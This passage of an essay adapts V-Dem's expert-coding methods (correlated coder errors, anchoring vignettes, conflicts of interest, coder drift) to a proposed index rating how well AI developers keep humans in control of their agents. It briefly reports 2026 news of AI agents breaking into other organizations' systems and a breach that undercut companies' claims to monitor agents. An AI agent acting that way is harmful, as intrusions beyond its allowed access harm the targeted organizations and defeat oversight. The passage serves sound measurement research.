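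| Developer | Each of the four public-evidence coders | Informed coder, pattern 1 | Informed coder, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In pattern 1, every developer has the same hidden problem, so the informed coder always rates two points lower than the others. The model would tend to estimate that she is strict and that her 1 means about the same as the others' 3. In pattern 2, only P and R have a hidden problem. Her ratings rank the developers differently from everyone else's, so the model would estimate a low β for her and reduce her weight. If her weight fell from 1 to 0.2 while the others kept theirs, P's average would rise from 2.6 to 2.9, ignoring the starting estimate. In both patterns, the score would reflect little of her extra knowledge.

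Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in coders' thresholds. It assumes that coders are right on average and make independent mistakes. That is reasonable for elections, which many people can observe, but here four coders are making the same mistake because they all lack access to the same records.

V-Dem's quality checks could add to the problem. According to Coppedge and colleagues, an algorithm flags experts whose latest ratings are implausible given their own past ratings and those of other experts. Staff then look for events in the country, such as a coup, that might explain the flagged ratings. They are very reluctant to overrule anyone, and have removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of more than 5,000 experts. An AI index that copied this check would flag its best-informed coder, and staff would find no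 public event to explain her ratings.

The informed coder may be wrong. The company may have shown her its best team or its worst, or she may have misread the records. To bring the example's average below 2, she would need more weight than the other four coders combined. Giving her that much weight requires a better reason than her own confidence, and agreement with the other coders can't be that reason.

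### When agreement means little

Coders who all rely on the same system card will tend to agree, and if the card is misleading, they will all be wrong in the same direction. The usual formula for the effective number of coders is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between any two coders' errors. With five coders and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. The five are worth little more than one.

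| Coders | Correlation of their errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Two coders with largely separate sources are more useful than 100 who have all read the same card. Increasing the number who read that card from five to 100 would achieve almost nothing.

The formula also changes the average in the example of the four 3s and the single 1. If the errors of the four public-evidence coders correlate at 0.8, together they count as about 1.2 independent coders. If the fifth coder's errors are equally large and independent of theirs, the best weighted average is about 2.1, compared with a simple average of 2.6. That is still too high if the records are representative, but the correction requires no judgment about who is more trustworthy.

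V-Dem's model has no such correction for shared sources, so the agreement would lead it to estimate high reliability (β) for all five readers of the card and a narrow margin of error.

Pemstein and colleagues dealt with a similar problem with ratings over time. Experts often give one rating to a long stretch of years, and V-Dem's software lets them drag it across decades. If the model counted every year separately, experts on stable northern European democracies would seem remarkably reliable. V-Dem therefore counts any period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation, though it concedes this is probably too cautious.

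An AI index could similarly count five ratings that cite only one system card as five interpretations of a single piece of evidence. The ratings would still be useful, because if coders read the same sentence and answer 1, 3 and 4, either the sentence or the scale is unclear.

Nobody knows how correlated AI coders' errors are. The people running an index could estimate this after a few years by comparing old ratings with evidence that came out later and checking how often coders had been wrong together.

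### Three ways to keep the evidence apart

Index staff could give every coder the same evidence file for each developer. Any disagreement would then come from differences in judgment. Coders would also spend less time searching, and nobody would miss a relevant passage on page 150 of a risk report. But errors would be more correlated, because if staff overlooked a document, all the coders would too. To limit this, coders could search independently and submit what they find before staff close the file, though it still couldn't include confidential records.

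Coders could also record the level of evidence behind each rating, such as company statements only, public evidence that an outsider has checked, employee accounts, or internal records. A statistical model could then let a rating's reliability depend on both the coder and the evidence the coder had seen.

Later evidence can show how much more reliable coders with higher levels of access are, which agreement between coders can't. Suppose new documents settle 20 disputed scores, and the coders who had seen internal records were right about 16 of them, while those who had read only company statements were right about eight. That would justify giving the better-informed coders more weight. However, such evidence takes years to emerge, and coders may exaggerate their access, for example by claiming to have seen code review logs when they saw only a slide about code review.

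The most informative option is to publish two scores, one based on public evidence and one based on all the evidence that any coder has seen. In the example, the developer would score 3 on the public evidence and 1 on the full evidence, and readers could see that the confidential records lowered the score.

To calculate the full-evidence score, it helps to have the informed coder rate the developer twice, first from the public file and again after seeing the records. She must give the first rating before she gets access, because she can't forget what she has read. If she moves from 3 to 1, the records account for the whole drop. If the others gave a 3 and she moves from 2 to 1, one point of the gap between her final rating and theirs comes from her strictness and one from the records, so the full-evidence score on their standard would be about 2. This is approximate because the steps between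 answers may not be equal.

Publishing one score based on public evidence and another based on all the evidence has serious drawbacks. If the score drops from 3 to 1 when confidential records are included, the public learns that the records contain something bad, so companies may refuse access to avoid this. Most developers would have only the public score, and journalists would compare one company's full-evidence 1 with a rival's public 3. The index should rank two developers only on scores of the same kind, and mark the pair "undecided" if either developer's full-evidence score could reverse the order. It should also wait until at least three coders have seen the records, as with coders whom a regulator clears to read its files.

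### Invented cases

V-Dem calls its invented test cases anchoring vignettes. Each describes an imaginary country and contains all the information needed to answer the question, so differences between coders' ratings show how they use the scale. V-Dem tries to write vignettes that fall near the boundary between two answers, where coders are most likely to differ. The first batch, in 2015 and 2016, had 116 vignettes for 31 questions.

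An AI index could write a complete vignette for the example indicator and a second version with a fact withheld:

- *Complete.* Agents at a company made 4,000 consequential changes last year. Engineers read 3,600 of them before they took effect. The other 400 came from one team with an exemption.
- *Withheld.* Agents at a company made 4,000 consequential changes last year. The company says that engineers review such changes. It knows how many they read but will not say.

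The correct answer to the complete version is 3. For the withheld version, the rules proposed earlier require the code "withheld" and a range of 0 to 4, because the company has made only a claim. Some coders will answer differently.

| Coder | Complete version | Withheld version | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Takes the company's statement at face value |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Treats silence as a bad sign |
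| 3 | 2 | 2 | Is stricter in general, but not because of silence |
| 4 | 3 | 0–4, "withheld" | Follows the index's rules |

Ordinary vignettes would show no difference between coders 1 and 2, because both answer 3 when they have all the facts. Their scores for real developers could easily differ by two points, because many facts are missing. The version of the vignette with facts withheld reveals this difference, and staff can then ask both coders to use ranges instead.

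Vignettes also help explain why coders disagree about a real company, although they can't supply the missing evidence. If the five coders in the earlier example agree on every complete vignette, the gap between 3 and 1 probably comes from their evidence or from how they treat silence, not from how they use the scale.

The main drawback of vignettes is the time they take coders. V-Dem makes them optional, and gives coders who volunteer vignettes for a random subset of the questions they have already answered, typically 20%. Response rates among returning experts have often approached 80%. Bad vignettes are another risk. In 2018, V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about a fifth of the total. A confusing vignette soon stands out in V-Dem because hundreds of experts rate them, but it might go unnoticed in an AI index with 15 coders.

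### Ties, secrecy and anonymity

V-Dem's ban on close ties would exclude most insiders if applied to AI companies. When impartial experts are hard to find, Coppedge and colleagues look for a group whose members hold a range of political views. This helps balance the coders' opinions but does less to balance their financial interests. A former employee with shares in OpenAI gains if OpenAI scores well and may also gain if Anthropic scores badly, and adding a critic of OpenAI to the panel does not reliably offset these incentives.

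People who own shares in an AI developer, or who work for one as employees or consultants, should not rate any developer. They can still supply evidence, which the coders would grade as they grade employee accounts. Excluding everyone with weaker ties, such as a research grant or free access to a model, would leave too few coders. The index could instead publish each score with and without those coders' ratings.

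Suppose three coders with grants each answer 3, and four without grants answer 2, 2, 2 and 1. The average is about 2.3 for all seven coders and 1.75 without the grant holders. The grant holders may have scored higher because they saw more evidence, so the gap doesn't prove bias. Bias becomes more likely if their evidence levels are no higher than the others'.

Being close to a subject doesn't always make people lenient. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings, and the only consistent pattern was that experts rated their own country more harshly. This may not apply to AI researchers, who, unlike most citizens rating their government, may own shares in the developer they are rating or need its permission to keep working.

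Confidentiality agreements may let a coder give a score but not explain it. V-Dem can manage with few explanations because its experts work separately and never have to persuade one another. An AI index would need an explanation when one informed coder's score is far from the rest. She could choose a statement from a fixed list, such as "I saw logs covering most teams", to reveal the kind of evidence she saw but not its content. A second coder under the same agreement could also check her reasoning.

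The company must agree to the release of a rating before the coder sees any records, because it might otherwise approve only favorable ratings. The index should also be free to report that a coder had access but gave no rating.

V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous, and neither confirms nor denies that a particular person took part, partly because some governments might harm the experts or their relatives. Governments also have a reason to pressure the experts, because international bodies use the scores in ways that can affect a country's status. AI companies would have a similar reason to pressure coders if investors or regulators began to use a human control index.

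Anonymity makes it harder for readers to judge coders' conflicts of interest. The index team could collect a signed declaration from each coder, let an outside auditor inspect the declarations, and publish only totals, such as "two of seven coders receive research money from a developer".

Evidence levels can also reveal who a coder is. V-Dem publishes individual ratings without names, but an entry showing that coder 7 has seen Google's internal records might be enough to identify that coder. The index should publish evidence levels only for groups of at least three coders. This protects coders, but the public can't see when a single informed coder disagrees with everyone else.

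### Have democracy experts grown harsher?

All of these measures deal with differences between coders, so they would not reveal a change that affected every coder at once. Political scientists have argued about whether such a change has influenced democracy scores.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng questioned the common view that democracy is declining around the world. They collected indicators that require little judgment, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, how large winners' vote shares are, and whether leaders evade term limits. Most showed no decline in democracy over the previous decade, though the number of journalists in jail had risen. An average of 12 such indicators kept rising slowly after 2000, while the expert-based scores of V-Dem and Freedom House, an American research organization, fell modestly.

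Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become harsher. In their model, all coders receive a common shock, for instance from increased news coverage of attacks on democracy, so that

change in score = real change + change in the shock

The number of reported attacks per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018, which could reflect more attacks or more reporting. V-Dem's model can't separate the two, because it assumes each coder's standards stay constant over time. Little and Meng also considered whether leaders had switched to subtler methods that only experts notice. They doubted this could explain everything, because such leaders should be winning more elections.

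Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied on behalf of V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that modern autocrats mainly weaken the press, courts and civil society, and that election results don't capture this well. A quarter or more of the 12 indicators were also missing for 43% of country-years. Knutsen and colleagues conceded that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at the same time, but they ran several tests and found little sign that this had happened.

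| What harsher experts should produce | What Knutsen and colleagues found | Why doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fairly uniform fall across countries and indicators | From 2012 to 2022, 32 countries fell, 11 rose and more than 100 showed no clear change; freedom of expression fell more often than the quality of elections | Harshness might affect some questions and countries more than others |
| Experts lowering their own earlier scores | Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed scores for any variable in 2019 or later, and not in a consistently pessimistic direction | Experts may judge new years more harshly and leave old ones alone |
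| Countries' scores changing more in step | One-year changes were, if anything, more varied than in the past | A slow drift would barely show from one year to the next |
| Disagreement that follows experts' ideology | Earlier research on corruption ratings found no favoritism toward ideologically similar countries | Experts who all became harsher would still agree |

The reasons for doubt in the last column vary in strength. The uneven pattern across countries is good evidence against a large shock that hit everyone equally, but the tests could easily miss a small one.

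In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng admitted that they had not tested for coder bias directly. They welcomed other researchers' tests but noted that none directly addressed the kind of bias they had proposed. They also pointed out that nobody had disputed their main finding, that measures of electoral competition had not declined.

Other research points to a small effect at most, or to a small decline. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* compared political scientists who rate American democracy for the research group Bright Line Watch. Those who also coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest, and the experts as a whole were more optimistic than the public. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores of three expert-based indices. It found a smaller decline that began later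 than some of the original scores suggested. The experts may have become somewhat harsher, or they may have noticed things the observable facts left out.

### Coding amid alarming news

AI coders are probably more exposed to a common shock than democracy experts. An expert on Ghana's courts can check the global mood against what happens in Ghana, but AI coders mostly follow the same few companies through the same news. In 2026 that news included agents breaking into other organizations' systems and company leaders calling for a slower pace. Little and Meng also worried that the people most willing to code might be those most concerned about democratic decline, and AI coders could be self-selected in the same way.

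The tests in the V-Dem dispute would be weaker for AI. With nine developers, a coder can't learn much from whether scores move together, especially since the companies copy each other's practices. Revisions of old scores would also be harder to interpret, because back-coding produces them anyway. The log of reasons helps with this, because if many coders lower an old score without citing new evidence, their standards have probably changed.

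A more direct test is to have the same coders rate the same vignettes every year, mixed with new ones so that the coders are less likely to remember their answers. Suppose the average score for real developers falls from 2.6 to 2.1, while the average for the unchanged vignettes falls from 2.8 to 2.5. Harsher standards would account for about 0.3 points of the drop, and the other 0.2 would reflect a real loss of control or new evidence. V-Dem rewrites vignettes that perform badly, but this test requires a core set that stays the same.

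If only the ratings of the withheld versions fall, coders have become more suspicious of missing evidence. This may be justified, since the Medicare breach gave coders good reason to put less trust in a company's general statement that it monitors its agents. The index should report this change separately rather than subtract it automatically, because it reflects coders' beliefs about missing evidence in general, not what any developer did that year.

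Experience may help coders make more accurate judgments. In Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, experts who had completed only one or two surveys were the most pessimistic and made the least accurate predictions, while those who had completed ten or more did better. Bright Line Watch says this finding can't settle the argument about democracy scores, and more accurate experts may be more likely to stay. Still, it is a reason for an index to keep its coders for several years.

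Standards could also drift the other way. Pemstein and colleagues found that when experts on the period before 1900 and experts on modern times rate the same years, the historical experts tend to give higher scores, probably because they are used to less democratic countries. Someone who starts rating AI developers in 2030, when it may be normal for agents to work unsupervised, might give a 3 to a company that would have earned a 2 in 2026. V-Dem now asks new experts to rate their country in 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well as in recent years. An AI index has no such history yet, but it could save its evidence files from 2026 and have every new coder rate them first.
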